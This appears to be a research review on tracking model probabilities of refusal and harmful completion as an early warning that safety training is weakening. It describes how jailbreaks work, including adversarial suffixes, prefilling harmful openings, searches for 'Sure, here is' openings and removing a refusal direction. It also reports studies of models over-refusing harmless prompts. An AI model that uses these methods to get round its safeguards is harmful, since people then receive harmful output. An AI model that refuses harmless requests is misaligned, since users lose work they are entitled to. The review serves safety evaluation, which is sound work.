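# Using model confidence on refusals and harmful completions as an early warning signal

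## What does a refusal rate leave out?

Developers train AI chat models to decline some requests, such as a request for help writing malware. To check that the training worked, testers give the model a list of harmful requests and measure the share it declines, called the refusal rate. This rate is based only on the text the model wrote. The model also computes a set of probabilities at every step of writing, and two models that decline every request on the list can differ a great deal in how probable a harmful answer was. Some researchers have therefore begun to look at these probabilities. They hope to see safety training weakening as a developer trains a model further or moves to a larger one, while the refusal rate still looks fine.

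### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", the tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the response.

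Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the toy example it picks "all" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about a third of the time. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while at 10 the four tokens are almost equally probable. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which testers often write as "temperature 0". Greedy decoding is used mostly for testing. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the usual method in practice, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

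Greedy decoding on real servers does not always give the same output for the same input, though in principle it should. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an unchanged model the same 200 mathematics problems twice with greedy decoding, and 16 answers switched between right and wrong. The main cause was that the server handled many requests at once. When they sent the requests one at a time, four answers still switched.

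### Safety training and the tests for it

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern model into four stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, instruction tuning teaches it to follow instructions, preference alignment trains it to give responses that people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains it on problems with checkable answers. Models learn to refuse mainly during instruction tuning and preference alignment. The instruction data include example answers that decline a request, such as an apology in reply to a question about obtaining someone's social security number. In preference alignment, the developer supplies a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so. For a question about how to embezzle money, the chosen response might be a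 refusal and the rejected one a tip about fake expense reports.

"Safety training" loosely refers to the parts of this work that aim to prevent harm. It lowers the probability of the rejected response, but nothing in the procedure brings that probability to zero, and softmax cannot output an exact zero for any finite logit.

Developers train a model in many small steps and save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Training often continues after safety training is over, because a company may fine-tune the model (train it a little more on a narrower set of examples) for its own purposes. This can gradually make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a warning would be useful during this later training.

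Testers also try to get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are changes to a harmful request, or to the settings of the system that receives it, meant to make the model comply. One kind adds a string of odd characters to the end of the request. A judge then labels each response as harmful or safe. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases like "I cannot", or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successes, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers use the term loosely. In one comparison the paper examines, a jailbreak method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while its rival had one.

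A model can answer a harmful request harmlessly, so its attack success rate is not simply 100% minus its refusal rate. Most jailbreak studies nonetheless treat refusing as the same thing as being safe. A model that refuses often may also be refusing the wrong prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using other language models to sort each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. How often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. On one benchmark, a model named Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of the toxic ones unsafely.

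The audit used greedy decoding "for reproducibility". This is a common and sensible choice, but it discards the information about probability.

### The early-warning hypothesis

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses, but it leaves out how close each outcome was, which the model's probabilities record. If further training slowly moves probability from refusing to complying, the probabilities change from the first step, whereas a refusal rate measured with greedy decoding cannot change until complying becomes more likely than refusing on at least one request. The early-warning hypothesis is that the probabilities might therefore move first. It combines two separate claims, that the same behaviour can come with different probabilities, and that the probabilities change early enough before behaviour does to be useful.

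A refusal rate can hide large differences in how likely models are to respond harmfully. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (*Refusal Is Not Robustness*, 2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, and all four had an attack success rate of 0% with greedy decoding. The researchers then followed the most probable alternative paths each response could have taken, had a judge label the outcomes, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total estimates the harmful probability, which is the chance that a response sampled for the request is harmful. It was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, a roughly hundredfold difference between the highest and lowest.

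A refusal rate can also miss a shift towards refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compares 658 pairs of prompts, each an original and a rewritten version, on one model. A phrase-matching judge detected no refusals of the rewritten prompts. Yet the average log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." was −24.5 after the originals and −8.4 after the rewritten versions. That difference in averages corresponds to a factor of about ten million in probability. The sentence still has a chance of only about one in 4,300 after the rewritten prompts, so a count of refusals would not register the change.

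Both results compare models or prompts at a single point in time, so they don't show whether the hidden differences appear before the visible ones during training.

### A model with two possible openings

A small calculation shows how the hypothesis is supposed to work and where it is weaker than it first looks. Suppose a model can begin its response with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer, and that this first token determines whether the model refuses or complies. The refusal gap is the refusing token's logit minus the complying token's logit. At a temperature of 1, the softmax probability of complying is 1/(1 + e^gap). Suppose also that further training shrinks the gap, and that the model receives 300 requests, all with the same gap.

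| Refusal gap | Probability of complying | Refusal rate, greedy decoding | Expected compliances, one sample per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25% | 100% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 100% | 36 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 100% | 81 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 0% | 219 |

As the gap shrinks from 6 to 1, the probability of complying grows about a hundredfold, but the greedy refusal rate stays at 100%. When the gap passes zero, the rate drops to 0%. The drop is this abrupt partly because every request was given the same gap. Real requests have different gaps, so some would cross zero before others and the greedy refusal rate would fall in stages. But each request would still switch from refusal to compliance without warning.

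The last column shows that sampling responses can also give an early warning. A tester who sampled one response to each request would probably see one compliance or none at a gap of 6, about five at a gap of 4 and about 36 at a gap of 2. At a gap of 4, the chance of seeing no compliance is already below half a percent. This tester would have a warning long before the greedy refusal rate changes, without looking at any logits. Similarly, if 0.211 is the average for the Mistral model above over the 100 requests, sampling one response to each should produce about 20 harmful ones. A greedy refusal rate is therefore easy to beat, and a probability score should be compared with a well-sampled refusal rate instead.

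A probability score could still be more useful than a refusal rate where compliance is very rare. If the gap falls from 10 to 8, the expected number of compliances among 300 samples rises from about 0.01 to 0.1, and the tester will almost certainly see none either time. The tester can measure the gap with one run of the model per request, without generating a response or using a judge.

Measuring a refusal rate also requires careful sampling. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts, using all 20 combinations of four temperatures and five random seeds. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once among refusal, partial compliance and compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at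 a temperature of 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when pooling across temperatures. These sample sizes are suitable for labeling a prompt but far too small for detecting a drift in rare compliance. If a model complies with a prompt 0.25% of the time, ten samples will all be refusals about 98% of the time.

Using too few prompts can also produce a false warning. Xu and colleagues tested whether several rounds of training a model on its own answers had eroded its refusals. With ten prompts, the refusal rate seemed to fall by 10 points, but with 50 the drop disappeared. Three repeats of their refusal test showed drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so they concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points. A developer who had run only the repeat with the 11.5-point drop might have stopped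 training unnecessarily.

A measured refusal rate also depends on the judge that labels the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates average 46% and 60%. Judge errors distort the rate more when real failures are rare. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as compliance, it adds about three false compliances to the 300 responses in the table, compared with 0.7 real ones at a gap of 6. A score computed directly from the logits avoids this error, but it assumes that the chosen tokens represent refusing and complying.

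### Checkpoints, model sizes and single responses

Researchers use very similar scores to compare checkpoints of one model, to compare models of different sizes, and to stop a single response while the model is writing it. "Early" means something different in each case, and the early-warning hypothesis is only about the first two.

Checkpoints give the cleanest comparison because the vocabulary, the prompts and usually the stock phrases stay the same while the weights change. *GradShield* (2026) reports that, in all three models it covers, the most likely first word in reply to harmful prompts was usually "I" at the start of fine-tuning, as in "I cannot fulfill this request", and later became "Sure". The paper plots a score based on the logits of such words beside the attack success rate. The score fell sharply during fine-tuning on one harmful example and stayed fairly steady during fine-tuning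 on one harmless example. The switch from "I" to "Sure" is not an early signal in itself, because greedy decoding would already write "Sure" at that point. Any warning would have to come from the probability of "Sure" rising while "I" was still more likely.

Models of different sizes are harder to compare. Developers train them separately, so no series of small steps connects one to the other. A warning here would be a sign in smaller models of what a larger one will do. The two Qwen2.5 models that Kapoor and colleagues tested have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Both had a harmful probability of 0.004 on the plain requests, and their scores under a set of 18 jailbreaks were 0.906 and 0.907. These results show no sign of a trend with size, though two models are too few to establish one. It makes sense to compare sizes within one family of models,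 since Al Hasan and Biswas found that patterns of refusal and compliance vary less within a family than between families.

When the warning is about a single response, the model's weights are fixed and "early" means within the first few words. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits of compliant and refusing words at every token of a response, across four models and three jailbreak methods. Successful and failed jailbreaks differed clearly within the first five tokens. A rule that cut responses off based on this comparison lowered the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plain harmless questions. This is a useful filter for a deployed model. But a score can sort one model's responses very well and still fail to warn, from one checkpoint to the next, that the model is about to start complying more often.

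## Which probability should be tracked?

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, but refusing is a property of a whole response. To track the probability of refusal, researchers have to choose particular tokens or texts to represent it. They have done this in several ways, and the resulting scores differ in how much compute and what access to the model they require, and sometimes even in the direction they move.

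Most of the scores rely on one operation. To find the probability of a text y after a request x, a tester feeds both to the model and reads off the probability it gave each token of y. Multiplying these gives the probability that a response begins with y:

P(y | x) = P(first token | x) × P(second token | x, first token) × … and so on to the end of y

The network computes the probabilities at every position in a single run, called a forward pass, without generating any text. Testers add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

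### Refusal openings

The refusal-opening probability adds up P(y | x) over a list S of phrases that begin refusals:

P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), over every phrase y in S

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this score to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. Their list includes "I cannot", "My apologies" and "It is illegal". When they trained a small Qwen model on ordinary examples mixed with refusals, the score for a harmless request about how hurricanes form reached about 10%.

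Adding the phrases' probabilities gives the correct total only if no phrase on the list is the beginning of another. This list contains both "I'm not able" and a longer phrase that starts with the same words, so a response that opens with the longer phrase is counted twice. If 10% of all responses begin with "I'm not able" and 6% of all responses begin with the longer phrase, the sum is 16% but the true figure is 10%. Deleting every phrase that extends another fixes this. Refusals that use none of the listed phrases are harder to deal with.

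Each phrase needs its own forward pass, but the passes are short and can reuse the computation for the request, so the score takes much less compute than generating responses. However, it requires the probabilities of specific tokens, including improbable ones, which services that return only the few most probable tokens at each position will often leave out.

The length of the phrase also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* breaks down the log-probability of "I can't fulfill that request." after the rewritten prompts mentioned earlier. Converted back to probabilities, the averages are about 25% for the first token, "I", 0.3% for "I can't" and 0.02% for the whole sentence. The first figure is weak evidence of a refusal, since "I" also begins "I can help". The words after "I can't" add little, because their probability once "I can't" had appeared was similar for both sets of prompts, at about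 11% for the original prompts and 8% for the rewritten ones. Nearly all the difference between the two sets was in "I can't". A short phrase that is specific to refusals may therefore be a better choice than a single token or a full sentence.

Developers can avoid the list by training the model to mark its refusals. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put one special token at the start of every refusal in the training data and another at the start of every ordinary answer. A single forward pass gives the probability of the refusal token, and an operator can choose the threshold above which the model refuses. The researchers caution that this probability may not be well calibrated. The token also does not guarantee that a refusal follows, so they still used a judge to measure refusal rates. Another risk for an early warning is that later fine-tuning on data without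 the special tokens would change how the model uses them more than it changes the refusals themselves.

### The refusal gap

The refusal gap uses only the first position of the response. *GradShield* computes it from a single pair of tokens:

gap(x) = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) instead collect the first tokens of real responses into a refusing list and an affirmative list. Their gap is the highest logit in the refusing list minus the highest in the affirmative list. Either version takes one forward pass.

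The softmax total cancels when one token's probability is divided by another's, so the gap equals log P("I") − log P("Sure"). A tester who cannot see the logits can therefore compute it from log-probabilities, provided the service returns both tokens. But a gap of 2.3 means only that the refusing token is ten times as probable as the complying one, whether the two together have 99% of the probability or 1%. A model could learn to comply with some other opening word while the gap barely changed. In one reassuring test in *GradShield*, the logit of "Sure" still rose significantly when the harmful training responses began with "I can help" instead of "Sure".

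Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define a version for whole responses, called the refusal preference margin:

m(x) = log P(refusal | x) − log P(answer | x)

This margin covers more than the first word, but it favours the shorter text. A 10-token refusal and a 100-token answer that both average 0.5 per token have log-probabilities of −6.9 and −69.3. The margin is then +62.4, although the two texts are equally predictable per token. The sign of the margin therefore means little by itself. Chen and colleagues use the margin to analyse how a training step changes a model's preference, which is sounder because neither text's length changes.

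### One harmful text, or one word of it

Harmful text can also be scored directly with the target-string log-probability, log P(y | x), where y is one fixed harmful text and x is the request. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a short target text about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents, and measured its probability after many different requests. This takes one forward pass per request. They point out that the measure misses the same instructions in a different word order, which are just as dangerous.

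The probability of a single harmful text can be far lower than the probability that the model complies. Suppose a harmful text is 50 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The text's log-probability is 50 × ln 0.5 = −34.7, or a probability of about 9 in 10^16. Testers will almost certainly never see this exact text, but the model might still be complying every time. If it has two equally probable choices at each of the 50 positions, and every combination is harmful, there are 2^50 (about 10^15) different harmful responses. Each has a probability of about 9 in 10^16, and these probabilities add up to 1.

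A second model refuses 99.99% of the time and otherwise recites one memorised harmful text. If that text is the target string, the string's log-probability is −9.2. The target-string score makes the second model look about a hundred billion times more dangerous than the first, although it is ten thousand times less likely to respond harmfully.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" can split the probability of a single answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the split by subtracting the probability of the wording on the test from the total probability of all the answer's synonyms. It also shows that unlisted wordings cannot change which answer comes first if their total probability is smaller than the difference between the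 top two answers. Lists of short openings can meet this condition. For example, if the listed refusals have 70% of the probability and the listed compliant openings have 20%, the remaining 10% cannot reverse the order. With a long harmful text, however, nearly all the probability of harm may be in wordings that nobody listed.

A target string can still be used to compare checkpoints of one model if the model's style stays about the same. But if fine-tuning teaches the model to write in bullet points, a target written as prose could become less probable even though the model complies more often.

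Jones and colleagues also measure the probability of one informative keyword in the target text, such as the name of a key ingredient:

P(keyword | x, the target text up to the keyword)

Measuring the keyword's probability after the start of the target sentence takes equally little compute and usually gives much larger numbers. But it assumes that an attacker can prefill the response, which means writing its first words for the model to continue, so the score skips the point where a refusal would normally begin. Suppose the chance that the model starts the target sentence rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, while the keyword's probability after that start stays at 80%. The model is now a hundred times more likely to produce the sentence as far as the keyword, but the keyword score hasn't changed.

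### Every harmful wording

The harmful probability counts all wordings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, leave it to a judge to decide which responses are harmful, so the probability can be written as a sum:

Q(x) = Σ P(y | x) × h(y, x), over all possible responses y

Here h is 1 if the judge labels response y harmful and 0 otherwise. There are too many possible responses to list, so the simplest estimate is the harmful share of a large sample. Jones and colleagues did this for one model, using a keyword search as the judge. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests, which is at least a million responses. Scoring a target string instead would have taken 10,000 forward passes. Angell and colleagues' method needs fewer samples, but it requires the model's weights as well as a judge.

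A model's harmful probability also depends on the cut-off score for counting a response as harmful. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

As with the refusal rate, subtracting the refusal-opening probability from 1 does not give the harmful probability, because a response can be safe without opening with a refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares a detector of refusal phrases with a safety classifier on 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. The two disagreed on 9,653 responses (about 11%), and in 92% of these the response contained no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. So a falling refusal-opening probability might only mean that the model has begun to decline in different words or give harmless answers.

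The scores that normally take little compute take more for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The first token after the request begins the reasoning, and the opening of the answer depends on that reasoning. To get a refusal-opening probability for the answer, a tester would have to sample many chains of reasoning, compute the score after each one and average the results. The definition of harmful probability needs little change. Angell and colleagues, who tested only models without such reasoning, suggest having the judge read only the final answer.

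### Length and tokenizers

Each additional token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so long phrases have lower probabilities than short ones. At 0.5 per token, a 3-token refusal has a probability of 12.5% and a 10-token refusal about 0.1%. This difference is correct when measuring how often responses begin with each phrase. But it makes comparisons between languages or models unreliable, because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may cut one refusal into a few pieces and an equivalent one into many.

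Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, faced this problem when they tested whether safety training, which is mostly in English, carries over to Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They considered AI judges unreliable in these languages, so they worked from probabilities. One of their scores is the same sum over refusal phrases that Lu and colleagues use. The other corrects for length:

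SLL(x) = the highest value of log P(y | x) / |y| among the phrases y in S

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the phrase. The score is the average log-probability per token of whichever refusal phrase does best.

The researchers gave three open-weight models harmful prompts in two versions, a literal translation and one that native speakers had adapted to the local culture.

| Language | SLL, literal | SLL, adapted | Refusal-opening probability, literal | Refusal-opening probability, adapted |
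|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.280 | −1.294 | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Hausa | −1.563 | −1.550 | 3.57% | 3.95% |
| Swahili | −1.742 | −1.757 | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| Twi | −2.512 | −2.506 | 0.23% | 0.23% |

The refusal-opening probability averaged 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the adapted ones. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models hardly ever begin a refusal in these languages. The probabilities may be low partly because the models often repeated themselves or switched languages, and a refusal in French would not match the list for a Twi prompt.

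The two scores differ on which language is safest, since Amharic has the best length-normalised score but the lowest refusal-opening probability. In Swahili, the adapted prompts lowered one score and raised the other, though differences this small could be noise. Oppong and colleagues prefer the normalised score for comparing languages because Amharic text breaks into so many tokens, but dividing by length may overcorrect. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 1% in two languages, and takes 4 tokens in one and 12 in the other. The total log-probability is −4.6 in both, but the average per token is −1.15 in the first and −0.38 in the second. The model then looks much more inclined to refuse in the second language, even though the probability is the same. This can easily happen when a word is split into many tokens, because the tokens after the first are often almost certain.

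Normalising by length is useful for comparing phrases of different lengths under one tokenizer. It is less reliable across tokenizers, and the result is no longer the probability of an event. When a tester tracks one fixed phrase across checkpoints of one model, normalising does not affect the trend, because it divides every value by the same number.

Holtzman and colleagues normalise differently, adjusting each answer's probability for how probable that answer is in that type of task generally. A refusal monitor could do something similar by comparing the log-probability of a refusal after harmful requests with its log-probability after harmless ones. A model that had started to refuse everything would then not appear to have become safer.

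### Comparing model families

Li and Liu found that raw values can differ widely between model families. On 520 harmful prompts, the median refusal gap was +1.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, +12.7 for Llama-3.2-1B and +14.8 for gemma-2-2b. The Qwen gap corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the refusing token, and the gemma gap to about 2.7 million to 1. Yet with greedy decoding, all three models began with a refusing token on at least 92% of the prompts. A gap of 1.5 is therefore normal for one model but would be a sign of severe damage in another.

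Measuring each model against its own version from before instruction and safety training makes families somewhat easier to compare. This training raised the gap by an average of 5.0 in the Qwen model, 11.4 in the Llama model and 11.6 in the gemma model, so on this measure the largest difference between families is about twofold instead of about tenfold. Using percentages of the starting gap does not make families comparable, because if fine-tuning halved both median gaps, the refusing token would still be favoured by about 570 to 1 in the Llama model but only about 2 to 1 in the Qwen model. The harmful probability is the better measure for comparing families, provided the requests, sampling settings and judge are the same.

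### Averaging over requests

Each of these scores applies to one request, so a monitor needs to combine them. The three obvious ways are to average the log-probabilities, average the probabilities or look at the highest values, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows three invented checkpoints of a model and the probability that each checkpoint complies with each of 100 harmful requests.

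| Checkpoint | Probability of complying | Mean log-probability | Mean probability | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% on 80 requests, 2% on 20 | −6.31 | 0.48% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 0.05% on 98 requests, 50% on 2 | −7.46 | 1.05% | 0.05% | 50% |
| C | 0.4% on all 100 | −5.52 | 0.40% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

From A to B, the mean probability doubles and the 99th percentile rises to 50%, because the model now complies half the time with two of the requests. The mean log-probability and the 90th percentile both fall, which on their own would suggest a safer model. From A to C, the mean log-probability rises while every other measure falls.

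The mean probability is the easiest to interpret. Multiplied by the number of requests, it gives the expected number of compliant responses if each request is sent once. The mean log-probability gives equal proportional changes equal weight, so a drop from one in a million to one in ten million has the same effect as a drop from 50% to 5%. This makes it sensitive to early movement on requests where compliance is still very rare, but it can hide a few serious failures. For one set of tests, Jones and colleagues convert it back to a probability by taking the geometric mean, e^((1/m) Σ log p) for m questions. The mean log-probability is also undefined if any estimate is zero, as often happens with sampling. A tester can replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the mean. Using one in a hundred million instead of one in a million lowers the logarithm for each of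 those requests by 4.6.

Jones and colleagues focus their forecasts on upper quantiles. They define Q(n) as the value that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, so Q(100) is the 99th percentile. Upper quantiles suit risks where an attacker needs only one success, but they are noisy because they depend on very few requests. A monitor that saves the score for every request can report all three summaries instead of committing to one.

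The wording of the requests has to stay fixed too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to write jailbreaks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful completion was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. Changing even a few test requests between checkpoints could therefore hide a real change in the model or make it appear to have changed when it hadn't.

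### The measures compared

| Measure | Needs for each request | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-opening probability | One short forward pass per phrase; probabilities of chosen tokens | How likely a response is to begin with a listed refusal | Refusals in other words; whether a response without a refusal is harmful |
| Length-normalised refusal log-likelihood | The same | Which of several phrases of different lengths the model finds most natural | How often the model refuses; reliable differences between tokenizers |
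| Refusal gap | One forward pass; logits, or log-probabilities of both tokens | Whether the first token is moving from refusing to complying, even when compliance is very rare | Anything after the first token; the share of probability on other openings; differences between model families |
| Target-string log-probability | One forward pass; probabilities of every token in the text | Whether one exact harmful text is becoming more likely | The probability of harm in any other wording |
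| Keyword probability | One forward pass with a prefilled response | Whether the model would supply a key fact once it had started to comply | Whether it would start to comply |
| Harmful probability | Many samples and a judge; also the model's weights for the method that uses fewer samples | How often the model responds harmfully, in any wording | Harm that the judge misses; very rare harm, if the sample is small |

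## What do jailbreaks reveal about the probabilities behind a refusal?

A jailbreak changes only the text that a model continues, not the model's weights. When one succeeds, the model must already have given harmful text a substantial probability in that context. The jailbreak literature is therefore also evidence about which probabilities safety training does and doesn't change.

### Changes near the start of the response

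Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and fed every pair to both versions of each model. At each position in the answer, they measured how far apart the two versions' next-token probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

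KL = Σ P_trained(v) × ln(P_trained(v) / P_base(v)), over every token v in the vocabulary

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose there are only two tokens, one refusing and one complying. If the base model gives the refusing token 20% and the safety-trained model gives it 99%, the divergence is 1.54. If those probabilities are 50% and 60% at a later position, the divergence there is 0.02.

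In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) reports the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

KL divergence measures every difference between two models, including style. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained one did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words. These tokens became rarer later in the response, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so part of the pattern probably has little to do with safety. Experiments that change the opening of a response give more direct evidence.

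Qi and colleagues made the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining alone had taught these models to continue a refusal once it had begun.

They then prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first few tokens of the harmful answers. The model gave almost no harmful answers on its own, but 42.1% of its responses were harmful with 5 prefilled tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five. Bach and colleagues report a similar rate of 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four tokens. The rate dropped to 0.2% when they penalised the tokens that the base model favoured, which suggests that the base model's remaining preferences matter even though few of those tokens are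 harmful in themselves.

Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. Suppose a base model gives a harmful answer a log-probability of −32, with −2 from the opening words and −30 from the rest. If safety training lowers only the opening's log-probability, from −2 to −12, the whole answer becomes about 22,000 times less probable. But once the opening is in place, the rest is as probable as before. In this example, the target-string log-probability would improve greatly, while the keyword probability would not improve at all.

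### Why the later tokens change less

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training examples. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason that comes from how models learn. Models tend to continue in whatever direction a text has already taken, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model predicts the rest of it fairly well, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. When a model trains on an example refusal, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the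 probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 1% therefore gets 99 times the push of a token with a probability of 99%.

The proof assumes that the base model predicts every later token with near certainty, which real models do not. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at roughly 0.5. The proof limits how much one training step can change a later position, and the limit is proportional to √(2ε), where 1 − ε is the probability of the next token. This factor is 0.14 when ε is 0.01, but 1 when ε is 0.5, which is no restriction. The theorem therefore explains why later tokens should change less, but not how much less in real models.

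Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the training signal weakens with distance from the start of the response because early tokens influence everything after them. A surprising token late in a response should therefore produce a small update if position matters, but a large one if predictability does. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that switch from harmful text to a refusal, up to 100 tokens into the response. Using only 256 harmful requests, this training cut the success rate of 5-token prefills from 42.1% to 2.8% and of 40-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%. That fits the predictability explanation somewhat better, though the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

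A long refusal at the start does not guarantee a safe ending either. Lyu and colleagues placed a short piece of harmful text partway through a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it went on to give harmful responses more than 75% of the time. Training Llama-2 to recover from harmful text at the start of a response helped only partly:

| Training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
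|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

These tests require control over the model's own response, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

For an early-warning score, it helps to split the harmful probability into two factors:

P(harm) ≈ P(complying opening) × P(harm, given a complying opening)

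The estimates here leave out harmful responses that begin with a refusal. Suppose a complying opening has a probability of 0.1%. If 42.1% of responses with that opening turn out harmful, as in the 5-token test, the probability of a harmful response is about 0.04%. If only 2.8% do, as after the recovery training, it is about 0.003%. The refusal gap could be the same in both cases, even though one model is 15 times as likely to respond harmfully.

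In a shallowly aligned model, a complying opening is already likely to lead to a harmful response. The probability of a harmful response therefore rises and falls roughly in step with the probability of a complying opening, and an opening score is a reasonable substitute for it. In a model with deeper safety training, further training could make a harmful response more likely after a complying opening without changing the probability of the opening itself. A tester can check for this by prefilling the same openings at every checkpoint and measuring how many of the responses are harmful.

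### The opening as the target of an attack

Many automated jailbreaks exploit shallow alignment. They search for a change to the prompt that makes a fixed affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible. Attackers use this opening as a proxy because estimating the probability of a harmful response for every change to the prompt would take far more compute than scoring a short opening.

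These attacks act on nearly the same quantity that the refusal gap measures, so the gap might show how much an attack has to shift that quantity. Li and Liu found that instruction and safety training had widened the gap on at least 97.5% of the prompts in each of three model families. They then searched for short additions to the prompt that narrow the gap, and the additions that left the smallest gap also tended to succeed most often. They call this a check of internal consistency because the search had selected for a small gap. But the same relationship held for random strings and a plain affirmative phrase, which no one had optimised to narrow the gap.

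They also examined the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activations that earlier research had linked to refusing. Removing this direction from Qwen2.5-7B raised the attack success rate from 0% to 60% with no change to the prompt, and one of their additions reached 52% without directly editing the activations. An addition shifted the activations away from the refusal direction 2.5 times as far as a random string did. The gap therefore seems to reflect part of the mechanism that makes the model refuse.

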